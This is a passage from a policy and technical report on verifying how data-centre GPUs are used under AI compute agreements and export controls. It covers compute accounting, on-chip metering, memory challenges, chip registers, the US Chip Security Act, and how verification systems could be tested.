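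GPU-hours = declared operations / (theoretical operations per hour × u)

Here is an invented balance for the data centre in Singapore over a 90-day quarter, with u = 40 per cent.

| Item | How the verifier gets it | Million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 10,000 GPUs × 24 hours × 90 days | 21.6 |
| Declared work | 2.59 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 40% of top speed | 18.0 |
| Idle time | Power meters | 3.5 |
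| Remainder | Capacity minus the other two | 0.1 |

At 40 per cent efficiency, the operator could have done about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations of hidden work in 100,000 GPU-hours. This is well below the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, so the operator seems to have complied.

But suppose the operator's software really runs at 42 per cent. The declared work then took only 17.1 million hours, and the remainder grows to almost a million hours, enough for nearly 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Even 41.3 per cent would leave room for a forbidden run. An error of about 3 per cent in one assumed number therefore makes the balance useless for this limit. Idle time is a smaller worry, because to hide the same run the chips would have to be working during about a fifth of the hours reported as idle, and a working power meter should reveal that.

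Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high efficiency, so that an operator can't gain hidden capacity by working faster than expected. But an honest operator who reaches only 40 per cent would fail a balance that assumed 42, and would have to explain almost a million hours despite having hidden nothing. They suggest giving such operators technical help to reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps with compensation. That would amount to technology transfer, which rival states may not want.

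A better estimate of u would help both sides. Exact reruns of the declared work can help with this, because they can expose an operator who has secretly switched to faster software. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could also require software whose rounding depends on the batch size, so that the verifier can detect extra requests hidden in a batch. Once the verifier knows the exact software, it can time the same work on the same type of GPU.

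Training adds another source of error because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that actually took 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An operator who falsely claimed to have done this recalculation could hide 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, five times the strict threshold. Inference normally involves no recalculation of this kind, so a data centre that only serves models is easier to audit.

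Random errors largely cancel out. If the estimate for each of the 1,250 servers were off by 5 per cent in a random direction, the total would typically be off by only about 0.14 per cent. An error in u doesn't cancel, because every server with the same software shares it. A separate balance for each server would still be useful, since 100 GPUs that did only hidden work would leave 12 or 13 servers with no declared work. To avoid this, the operator would have to spread the hidden work thinly across many servers. Kimpson's current sensor could serve as a cross-check here, as it usually detected hidden training within a few seconds.

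Any job that the verifier can't check belongs in the remainder, even if it is harmless. Baker and colleagues propose moving work such as climate simulation to ordinary processors or developing a separate check for it. A cloud company with many kinds of customers would probably have a large remainder for this reason alone.

### Counting operations on the chip

A trustworthy meter on each GPU would replace the assumed efficiency with a measurement. Some error would remain, because the meter would count every operation the chip performed, including repeated ones, and the verifier would still need to know how many operations the declared work should have taken. Rerunning a sample of that work with the same kind of meter could provide an estimate. Ansari compares three designs for such a meter.

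The cheapest design uses the performance counters already in GPUs. According to a RAND report that Ansari cites, the H100 counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic to other chips. The RAND researchers suggest adding logic that would cap these counts according to a licence. However, the counters exist for debugging, and software can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari therefore considers this the weakest design against a dishonest operator.

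A daily total from each GPU would show how busy the operator was, but probably little about the work. More detailed readings are riskier because the number of low-level operations can depend on the values a program is processing. CounterSEVeillance, a set of attacks mentioned by Gloria Z, exploited this by using performance counters to recover secrets from a protected environment. A regulator who wants to use the counters should have the readings added up inside the building and receive only the total.

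The second design, by Petrie, spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs and holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block disables its circuitry until it receives a new licence with a valid signature from the authority. The block generates a random number for each licence, so the operator can't reuse an old licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, though each is exposed on the surface of the chip.

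This design limits a chip's total use instead of measuring it. The authority knows how much use it has licensed, and the chip can't have done more. If the authority issues licences only for declared work, any hidden work has to use the same allowance. The authority learns nothing about the work itself. However, an operator will want some spare allowance for busy days, and a spare 3 per cent would again leave a remainder that could be used for undeclared work.

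The third design, Petrie and colleagues' flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), could prove more than the other two while revealing less. Its guarantee processor sits in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, between the chip and the outside world. For each piece of work, the processor issues a signed "receipt" recording what data went in, what came out and how many operations it took. Other guarantee processors combine these receipts into broader ones, ending with only a statement such as "no job on these chips contributed to a run above the limit, and the jobs add up to the full capacity". The processor can also certify that a chip was idle or switched off.

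The design still needs a way to count the chip's operations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* assumes that the guarantee processor can keep a running count, and lists performance counters, the chip's instructions and power use as possible sources for it. The design's main advantage is that a large hidden training run would have to send results from one chip to another through the guarantee processor. To check that the chip followed its instructions, the processor could repeat a random part of each calculation, which would take roughly 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU.

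The volume of records would be manageable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates 10 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, or about 78 gigabytes over a quarter. Ansari is more worried about speed, because everything entering or leaving the chip must pass through one processor, and says that how much this would reduce performance is an open question. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's NVLink connections, which is only part of the overhead, would take computing power equal to roughly 3 per cent of the chip's own. Ansari also notes that relying on one processor creates a single point of failure.

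None of the three is ready to serve as a meter that an operator can't falsify. Chips on sale today include the counters, but as a debugging tool. Ansari cites an assessment of on-chip metering in general that found no working prototypes. A FlexHEG prototype does exist, but it relies on detailed power measurements, so it probably shares many of the weaknesses of other power sensors.

Ansari recommends adapted counters for domestic regulation in the near term and guarantee processors for treaties. That seems right, provided the regulator checks the counters against something the operator doesn't control, such as the regulator's own power meters. Because new hardware is years away, states that want a treaty sooner would have to accept the wider margins of error described above.

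### Challenging and wiping the memory

A verifier can also limit hidden work by checking what is in a GPU's memory, because a GPU can only work on data it can reach quickly. Gloria Z describes a memory residency challenge, in which the verifier asks the GPU to do a calculation with the approved model's weights in a very short time. The GPU can answer in time only if the weights are already in its own high-bandwidth memory, because fetching them from elsewhere takes too long.

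Suppose the weights on each GPU take up 60 of its 80 gigabytes. An H100 reads its own memory at about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so a calculation that uses all the weights takes at least 20 milliseconds. Fetching them from the server's main memory, at about 64 gigabytes a second, would take almost a second. A neighbouring GPU could supply them over NVLink in roughly 130 milliseconds, so the time limit should be well below that. The verifier should also challenge all eight GPUs in a server together. If the challenges come at random times, the operator can't remove the approved model to make room for another without risking a failed challenge.

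The other 20 gigabytes are still available for hidden work. Across 10,000 GPUs that is 200 terabytes, far more than a forbidden training run would need. The verifier could have the operator fill the free space with random data and include that data in the challenge. But a live service needs the space for customers' conversations, which change constantly, so this would work better on GPUs that the operator has declared idle. The challenge also makes hidden work more awkward without measuring it, because it checks only what is in memory, not how the GPU spends its time between challenges.

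In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the operation count begins with switching each accelerator off long enough to erase its memory. Otherwise, a developer could load a half-trained model before the count started and leave the earlier work out of the total.

Unannounced wipes during normal operation could also disrupt a hidden run by destroying whatever it had not saved elsewhere. The run would survive if the operator kept a copy on a disk or sent one over the network, so the verifier would have to wipe or seal the server's disks and monitor the network. A model with 90 billion parameters takes up about 180 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Sending one copy would take nine years over a hidden radio link of 5 kilobits a second, but could take seconds over an unmonitored network cable. The wipes would also interrupt an honest operator's service while the machines restart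 and reload the approved model.

Future memory chips might do some of this checking themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 workshop proposal for "guaranteeable memory", a memory component for verifiable AI work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that today's high-bandwidth memory has little or no programmable computing ability, but that major manufacturers are trying to add it. A processor inside the memory could record snapshots of what the GPU was working on. Every leading accelerator uses high-bandwidth memory and few companies can make it, so operators would find it hard to avoid.

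### Chips that are not in the register

All these methods apply only to chips the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared clusters inside known data centres from clusters at undeclared sites.

At a known site, inspectors can compare the serial numbers in the racks with the register, look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and check whether the cooling equipment matches the declared load. A hundred extra H100s would draw about 125 kilowatts, around 1 per cent of what the declared GPUs use. That could easily go unnoticed in the building's total electricity bill, but the 12 or 13 servers holding the GPUs would fill several racks, and an inspector with access to every room should be able to find them.

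To account for work at an unknown site, the verifier has to start with the supply of chips. A register would give each advanced chip an identity at the factory and track it through every sale until its destruction. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips of this class in 2023. Subtracting the chips at known sites and the chips destroyed from the total made gives the number unaccounted for. An operator could report a working GPU as broken, so the verifier should ask to see any GPUs reported as broken.

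Small errors matter here as well. If a register of a million chips were 99.9 per cent complete, it would miss 1,000 chips, which at top speed could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under 12 days. The register could also miss chips that were sold before it began or have already been smuggled. Ansari suggests that customs data could help trace some of these by showing unusual flows of chips through intermediary countries.

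The verifier can also look for undeclared data centres. Infrared satellite images can reveal their heat, but not whether they are doing AI work. This is more promising for a facility with 10,000 GPUs than for one with 100, whose heat would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary office building's. Baker and colleagues limit their own proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A treaty with a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would therefore forbid runs much smaller than those their methods are meant to catch.

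Where the technical methods fall short, Baker and colleagues suggest using intelligence agencies, interviews with staff, and whistleblowers. A whistleblower's employer may be watching, so they propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls. If all of them have to go, the visit doesn't identify the person who reports something. They observe that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might talk. But a hidden site with 100 GPUs might need only a few employees, and the operator could choose them for their loyalty.

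## Why workload checks meet more resistance than location checks

In December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a bill that would require a check that buyers had not diverted exported AI chips to countries such as China. The bill would not require anyone to report what the chips run. Workload checks meet more resistance partly because they are harder to build, and partly because they involve more companies and put more valuable secrets at risk.

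The table compares a delay-based location check with an attested report of the model served, for the 10,000 GPUs in Singapore.

| | Location check | Workload check |
|---|---|---|
| Data disclosed | Which chip answered, when, and its greatest possible distance from a landmark | Whether the approved model ran, plus whatever software the reviewers have to read |
| Changes to the customer's software | None | The work moves into a confidential virtual machine, and reviewers approve each new version |
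| Performance cost | Almost none | About 4% on average in Nvidia's test, 7.5% at worst |
| Parties who must cooperate | Chipmaker, operator, landmark hosts | Chipmaker, CPU maker, operator, model developer, code reviewers and any tenants |
| Keys trusted | The GPU's | The GPU's and the CPU's |
| Effect of a false alarm | Another measurement, then perhaps a site visit | An accusation that the operator may have to answer with secret records |
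| Legal footing | Nvidia's terms for some customers, and a bill close to passage | No requirement in that bill |

### Technical burdens

A location check works the same way whatever the chip is doing. The chip signs a number, and the customer's program keeps running unchanged. A workload check depends on the program. If the GPUs in Singapore had 40 tenants and each tenant updated its software weekly, reviewers would have to approve about 2,080 versions a year, while the location software could stay the same.

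The slowdown from confidential mode also costs the operator the equivalent of about 390 of its 10,000 GPUs. At $30,000 a chip, that is almost $12 million, far more than landmarks for the whole world would cost. The comparison is a little unfair to workload checks, because in return for the 4 per cent of capacity it loses, the operator also gets confidential computing, which it may already be selling to customers.

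A stolen GPU key undermines both location and workload checks, but the workload report also depends on the CPU's key, which physical attacks such as TEE.fail can expose.

False alarms create a problem that better chips would not solve. If a GPU in Singapore fails its location check, an inspector can go to the rack and read the serial number, which reveals nothing sensitive. If the GPU fails a workload check, the regulator will want to see the prompt, software or power trace that caused the alarm, which the scheme was supposed to keep private. A sealed evaluation room can keep this material in the building, but an honest operator still has to prove its innocence using its most sensitive records.

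### Commercial and political burdens

A cloud company can agree to a location check without involving its tenants much, because the check reveals nothing about their work. A workload check needs the tenants' consent, because they would have to move their software, let reviewers read at least some of it, and perhaps renegotiate contracts with their own customers. Tenants who object can rent elsewhere, so the first cloud company to adopt workload checks risks losing business to the rest. A rule for all cloud companies would remove that disadvantage, but only within one regulator's jurisdiction.

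Existing law also makes it easier for governments to ask about location. Export controls already restrict where goods may go and who may receive them, so a government that licenses a shipment to Singapore has an obvious reason to ask whether the chips are still there. It would find it harder to justify why the Commerce Department should know which model a hospital in Singapore uses. The European Union has a stronger legal reason to ask about workloads, because its AI Act sets a threshold for training compute.

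The difference in resistance is greater between states. The Singaporean government might not mind the US government knowing that a chip is in Singapore, but it would probably object to a foreign agency checking what its companies and ministries compute, even if the agency received only a yes or no, because the agency would have chosen the question.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for location checks is the Chip Security Act. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). By July its sponsors were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *Chips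 bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, described plans to include it in the Senate version of the defence bill alongside two other bills on chips and China.

That effort had nearly succeeded by early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed. People familiar with the talks said the three bills had changed little and expected the finished defence bill within days. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for the last half century. Leading Democrats also support the idea. Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) report in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* that Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker of the House, wanted the bill to include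 "ironclad" legislation to keep AI technology from China. The Chip Security Act was therefore likely to become law.

The negotiators had not released the final wording, but Huizenga's June proposal for the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is probably a good guide. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require every covered chip sent abroad to have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted it to "destinations of concern". Covered chips are advanced accelerators designed or marketed for data centres, and destinations of concern are countries under an American arms embargo and any others that Commerce adds.

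This is a narrower requirement than tracking. Commerce would not need to know which building a chip is in, only that the chip has not gone to a forbidden country. The amendment permits four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations by an American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that all the chips are accounted for;
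- "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server", using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of them, that Commerce decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The second option uses "attestation" in its everyday sense. A company makes a statement about its chips and certifies that it keeps secure control of them from operation to disposal. The chips don't have to sign anything. This might be the cheapest route for an American cloud company in Singapore. The local company with 10,000 GPUs would have to either persuade Commerce that it was reliable or accept inspections or pings.

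Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end-user, and require chip designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. Such a record would help find chips that never report, which a location check alone can't do. But the amendment doesn't define "end-user", so it is unclear whether the record would list the tenants who rent a chip or only the company that owns it.

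The amendment gives operators some protection against false alarms. Commerce may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but it must first allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. An operator whose network cable failed would have a chance to fix it before the failure became an export-control case.

Some supporters of tighter controls think the bill is too weak. Rehman, a self-described non-expert, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. This criticism of the wording is fair, though Commerce could still require unannounced visits in its rule. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long and wants Commerce to treat them as upper limits.

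### How "workload verification" left the bill

The first version of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) went further. It would have required location verification within 180 days and made Commerce study additional mechanisms within a year, including "workload verification methods" and ways to change how a chip works after someone has acquired it illicitly. If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it would have had to require them on exported chips within two years.

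Later drafts removed most of this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up version from July, appears to strike out both subjects. It also extends the first deadline to a year and adds that the law does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch. In August, another House draft (2025) called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". By June 2026, the basic requirement covered only whether someone had illegally diverted the chip and no longer mentioned location.

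The purpose of the further study changed along with the list. The Senate's original wording covered preventing and detecting "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, which could include a barred company renting them. The June amendment mostly replaces this with detecting illegal diversion. None of the drafts includes a reason. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. It is only a guess that the same pressure could have led to the removal of workload verification.

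Workload checks could still return under the June amendment. Commerce would study improvements to the mechanisms within two years and then annually for three more, and could examine "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use or access. That wording is broad enough to include a workload check. However, Commerce would no longer have to require whatever it found useful, only that it "may" do so.

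It would also take a long time. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the main steps would be due as follows:

| Step in the June 2026 amendment | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports on possible mechanisms and their costs | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes a rule | September 2027 |
| Final rule, with a mechanism required on exported chips | End of 2027 |
| First study of improvements | End of 2028 |
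| Any new requirement based on that study | End of 2030 |

A workload requirement would also face legal arguments. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. That clause is mainly about kill switches and geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area, but a chipmaker could argue that a mode that slows inference by 4 per cent also hinders the chip. Under the amendment, Commerce must also weigh performance losses and prioritise reducing confidentiality risks, both of which favour a location check.

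The amendment doesn't apply to chips in the United States either. This makes the bill easier to pass, because American developers can train models at home without new checks. It also makes the bill less useful for an international agreement. A rival state would want evidence about American data centres, and a system that covered only exported chips would provide none.

Congress is instead trying to control remote use by restricting customers. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other bills in the defence package, includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to Eastland. Enforcement would depend on identifying the tenants, as it does with the Commerce Department's November rule on rented computing.

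### Location checks are contested too

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports, citing MIT Technology Review, that the group called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told the magazine in November that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives in private, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

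Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Nvidia's own product is stronger evidence that location checks are feasible. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install Fleet Intelligence so that the US government could audit where their chips are.

A better objection is that location checks are untested. Inventories and site visits are familiar, but a monitoring service that cooperative customers install has not yet been tried against many determined smugglers. The cost is also uncertain. Shepardson and colleagues report that Nvidia could face new compliance costs and reporting obligations. The landmarks are cheap, so most of the expense would probably come from keeping records and following up on chips that fail the check.

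Another objection is that customers will buy from other suppliers. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Townhall, 2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the chip bills with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, known as "ITAR-free" after the regulations they avoided. The writer, who voted for that law, fears that new requirements on American chips will have the same effect. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

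The satellite case shows that export rules can drive buyers away, but it is a better argument against bans and heavy licensing than against a location check. Under a location check, a buyer in Malaysia who already has permission to receive Nvidia's chips would have to install some software or accept an inspection. Huawei's growth is also weak evidence about location checks, because it came before the Chip Security Act and in a country where other American rules already restrict the best chips. The June amendment also lets Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and foreign chips are plentiful enough to undermine them.

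Distrust of the seller could still matter. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. Whether or not the accusation is true, it shows that a government can treat even a location check as foreign surveillance. A Chinese regulator who objects to an American company learning where a chip is would object much more strongly to a report on what the chip runs.

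The limits in the June amendment address some of these fears. They clarify that this law does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but they don't prohibit one. Foster has also said he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. A foreign buyer could reasonably worry that accepting a location check now would make that step easier.

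Supporters reply that the smuggling is already serious. In Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, cites criminal charges in March 2026 against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. His committee had also concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. Moolenaar adds that the Trump administration's AI plan supports location verification. These are good reasons to find out where chips go, but they do little to justify checking workloads, since a prosecutor can prove smuggling without knowing what anyone computed.

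### What exporters could check within a year

IAPS's 2026 guide to verifying chip exports covers methods that the authorities could put into use in about a year. It divides them into checks on where a chip is, who has it and what they use it for.

The summary recommends more thorough background checks on the chip's user. An exporter would use specialised software to search company filings and other public records for hidden owners or links to barred companies. This could expose a shell company before it receives any chips. The checks would not continue after the sale, so a buyer could pass and later rent its GPUs to someone else.

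The summary's method for checking use relies even less on the chip itself. A customer declares its planned use, and the exporter compares the declaration with corporate records and other public information about the customer's business. A furniture importer that ordered 1,000 GPUs to "run a chatbot" would attract attention. The company in Singapore, which does serve an AI model, would pass even if it also planned to train a forbidden one. Unlike a workload attestation, this method doesn't test whether the declared use happened, only whether it is plausible.

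This choice is some evidence that workload attestation isn't ready for export enforcement, but it doesn't mean that it can't work. IAPS selected methods for their cost and near-term feasibility, and many export violations concern who the customer is. For those, a company register may be more useful than a signed hash of a model.

The guide was also written for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department with a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but IAPS expects that this would not completely close the gap. The bureau could probably handle a list of chips that failed to respond to a landmark, but it would struggle to review thousands of software versions a year.

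IAPS suggests that exporters or accredited private auditors could do more of the verification, although no accreditation system exists yet. The same auditors could eventually review software for workload checks. IAPS also thinks that experience with export verification could help with monitoring future international agreements. That seems plausible for chip registers and site visits, which both exports and agreements would require. It seems less plausible for workload checks, because an export scheme based on public records would give nobody practice in running them.

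### Whether customers will pay for the harder check

The most encouraging argument for workload checks is that companies are already buying the necessary hardware for their own reasons. If a data centre already runs in confidential mode to protect customers' prompts or a developer's weights, producing a report for the regulator adds little to the 4 per cent slowdown from that mode.

Commercial demand should therefore reduce the technical burdens over time. It has helped location checks in a similar way. Nvidia first sold Fleet Intelligence as a way to find faulty and idle GPUs, and the June amendment lists better inventory management among the possible benefits of chip security mechanisms.

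But customers pay for protection from the operator. They don't necessarily want a regulator to learn anything, and some may be buying privacy partly to keep governments out. A bank that chose a confidential service because nobody could inspect its prompts might leave if the operator added a safety classifier, even one that ran inside the protected area and reported only serious violations. The operator could instead offer a report that covered only which model it served, which would be easier to sell but would not reveal whether the approved model was being used for forbidden work.

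This demand also doesn't cover the chips that may worry a regulator most. A developer training a new model on its own GPUs has no outside customer to reassure and has strong reasons to keep the details private. Most cloud customers also seem willing to accept processors that don't resist physical attacks, while a regulator may need stronger security.

Private inference can currently interfere even with location checks, because Fleet Intelligence can't provide attestation for machines in confidential-computing mode. Nvidia could probably fix this, and doing so would be a useful early test of whether one system can serve both customers and regulators.

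Governments could offer a different reward, easier access to chips. The Senate's original bill said that security mechanisms could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries. The June amendment would direct Commerce to recommend any changes that would give more flexibility to countries receiving chips with such mechanisms. A buyer might then welcome a check it would otherwise resist, because passing would bring faster licences or more GPUs.

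The same bargain could apply to workload checks. The tenant with 1,000 GPUs in Singapore needs a licence under the November rule if its parent company is Chinese. A reliable report that those GPUs only served an approved model and were never used for training could give Commerce a reason to grant the licence. Without the report, Commerce has to decide from what it knows about the company.

The reward is still too vague to change many decisions. The amendment asks for recommendations but doesn't promise any buyer a licence, and the flexibility it describes is for chips that pass a diversion check. US policy on China is also becoming more restrictive. Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months, so a Chinese buyer could not gain access to those chips by proving how it used them. Countries such as Malaysia and Singapore are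 better candidates because the United States already allows large shipments to them and is mainly concerned about who else might use the chips.

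## What is needed before production use

A government that offered export licences in return for workload reports would want to know when it could rely on those reports. Researchers often answer "near-term", but they mean different things by it.

IAPS's guide to checking chip exports uses "near-term" for methods that the authorities could put into practice in about a year. In Ansari's September 2026 survey of ways to govern inference, the technology behind a near-term method exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration or scaling up. Ansari's April 2026 survey of hardware methods defines the term by technology readiness instead of years, as levels 4 to 6 on a nine-level engineering scale. At level 4, components work in a laboratory, and at level 6, a prototype works in realistic conditions. Cankaya puts "near-term" in the title of a design that is required to be deployable within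 weeks or months, but several of its parts still need development and testing.

### What the ratings measure

Ansari's two surveys each rate 20 methods. These are the ratings that matter most here:

| Method | Rating | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each request | Currently deployable | September |
| Location check by signal delay, in software | Near-term | April |
| Attested inference inside a TEE | Near-term | September |
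| TEE attestation of AI workloads, including training | Requires R&D | April |
| Location check built into tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D | April |
| On-chip metering of operations | Requires R&D | April |
| Signed certificate for every output | Requires R&D | September |

The two TEE ratings differ partly because inference is easier to protect than training. A frontier training run spans hundreds or thousands of chips, and Ansari's April rating assumed, based on outdated information, that confidential computing could protect only one GPU at a time. A model used only for inference can often fit in one server, and the hardware to protect that server is on sale. Ansari found that none of the four large providers in the September survey (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) lets customers get an attestation through the API they use to query a model. Ansari attributes this to the providers'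 product decisions, not to missing technology. The survey leaves out smaller companies such as Tinfoil, which already sells attested inference, so a single site could be ready sooner than the rating suggests.

The ratings also measure different things. The April rating for TEEs is for "governance-grade" use, which has to withstand an owner who attacks the chip. The September rating covers only whether the technology is available. Ansari assesses attackers separately, and judges attested inference adequate against an operator of medium capability but only partly effective against a state. The judgement about medium-capability operators looks generous now that researchers can forge attestations with a device costing less than $200.

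The scale's definitions changed between the April and September surveys, although the September survey describes the two scales as identical. In April, "requires R&D" meant that a method was plausible but had no working prototype, while in September it meant roughly five to ten years of work. Applying the September definition to on-chip metering would contradict the estimate Ansari cites, which is 18 months to four years of development.

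One person assigned all the September ratings. A second rater checked a random seven of the 20 methods, agreed on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That figure gives partial credit for near misses, and without partial credit kappa is 0.53. Because only seven methods were checked, changing one rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. Nobody rechecked the assessment of attackers. The evidence about providers came from a keyword search of documents saved in May 2026, including an Amazon manual of about 4,800 pages. The ratings are a reasonable guide to which methods are further along, but a regulator can't use them to determine whether a particular system works.

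### Running at full size

Suppose the company in Singapore opens a second site with 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 125 servers of eight, and again claims to serve only the approved model, M. The regulator needs tests to decide whether to accept the site's attestations.

The system should first run at full size under a normal load. All 125 servers would have to send valid reports, with each of the 1,000 GPUs appearing exactly once. Servers that crash would have to restart and pass the check again without anyone disabling the check. Nvidia already supports eight B200s in one protected unit, and Corvex has announced a production service on similar machines, so this is probably the easiest test. It would be much harder at a site that trains frontier models, because each job would span many of these units.

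Cankaya's network taps are further from ready. Their cost estimate assumes that the total traffic into and out of a group of GPUs is at most about 100 times the traffic from customers' requests, and nobody has established whether this is true in real data centres. The design also needs an "active warden", a device that removes messages hidden in the timing or headers of network packets. The most advanced one Cankaya found is a commercial switch reprogrammed at Rice University. A treaty would probably need a simpler version hardwired into a chip, which nobody has built. The engineering company Amodo Design is testing whether optical splitters work at the speeds of an AI cluster's internal links, and has begun experiments on wiping memory.

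The sealed evaluation room has some precedents. Arms-control researchers built CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes. TrustGuard, a separate project, uses a small device to check a processor's work before releasing the results. The device's prototype needed 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough to make a mathematical proof of correctness realistic. But Cankaya still has basic questions about an AI version, including how to supply the room with electricity and install each side's computers securely.

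### Measuring and rebuilding the software

A tester can check whether the measurement is complete by changing one setting at a time, such as a start-up argument or the safety-filter configuration. Each change has to either alter the measurement R or prevent the program from starting. The tester should also try to load an adapter after launch, and the program should reject it.

This only covers settings the tester knows about. To find others, the tester can record every file, argument and environment variable that the program reads as it starts, then compare them with the measured list. Security companies such as Trail of Bits already do audits of this kind for private-inference services. A shared list of settings to check would save each auditor from having to rediscover the same gaps.

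In the build test, two teams compile the same source code on separate machines and must get the same R. Open-source inference software could pass if its developers prepared it for the test. Proprietary software is harder to test because the second team would have to work on the company's premises.

A company can also use good build records for exact reruns. These need much of the same information as the attestation, so one file could support both.

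### Finding the error rates

The regulator needs to know how often the system fails honest servers and how often it misses violations. If the regulator can tolerate one false failure a week across the site, the trial has to last at least three weeks. If no false failures occur in that time, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below one a week, assuming that false failures occur independently. A trial that includes software updates and hardware repairs would be more convincing, because false failures are probably more common during them.

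Testers can measure how often the system misses violations by staging some. If the true detection rate were 95 per cent, the chance of catching n staged violations in a row would be 0.95<sup>n</sup>. That falls below 5 per cent at n = 59, so catching 59 out of 59 would give 95 per cent confidence that the system detects at least 95 per cent of such violations. To show a detection rate of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence, it would have to catch 299 out of 299. These figures apply only to the kinds of cheating the testers thought of, so someone other than the system's developer should choose which violations to stage.

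Workload classifiers show why a technique with a high readiness rating still needs this test. Ansari rates them as deployable now in cooperative settings, citing 95 per cent accuracy at recognising AI training. At that accuracy, a single check of the 1,000 GPUs would misclassify about 50. Kimpson and other researchers have since measured error rates for power-based monitors, but only in short trials on a few GPUs or in simulations.

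### Attacking it and recovering from a flaw

Independent testers should then try to forge a report or run an undeclared model. Cankaya warns that a dishonest operator could rehearse attacks in secret on a copy of the equipment and use only those that work reliably. The testers therefore need the same advantages, including the full design, spare servers and several months. They also need permission to publish what they find, perhaps after a delay for repairs.

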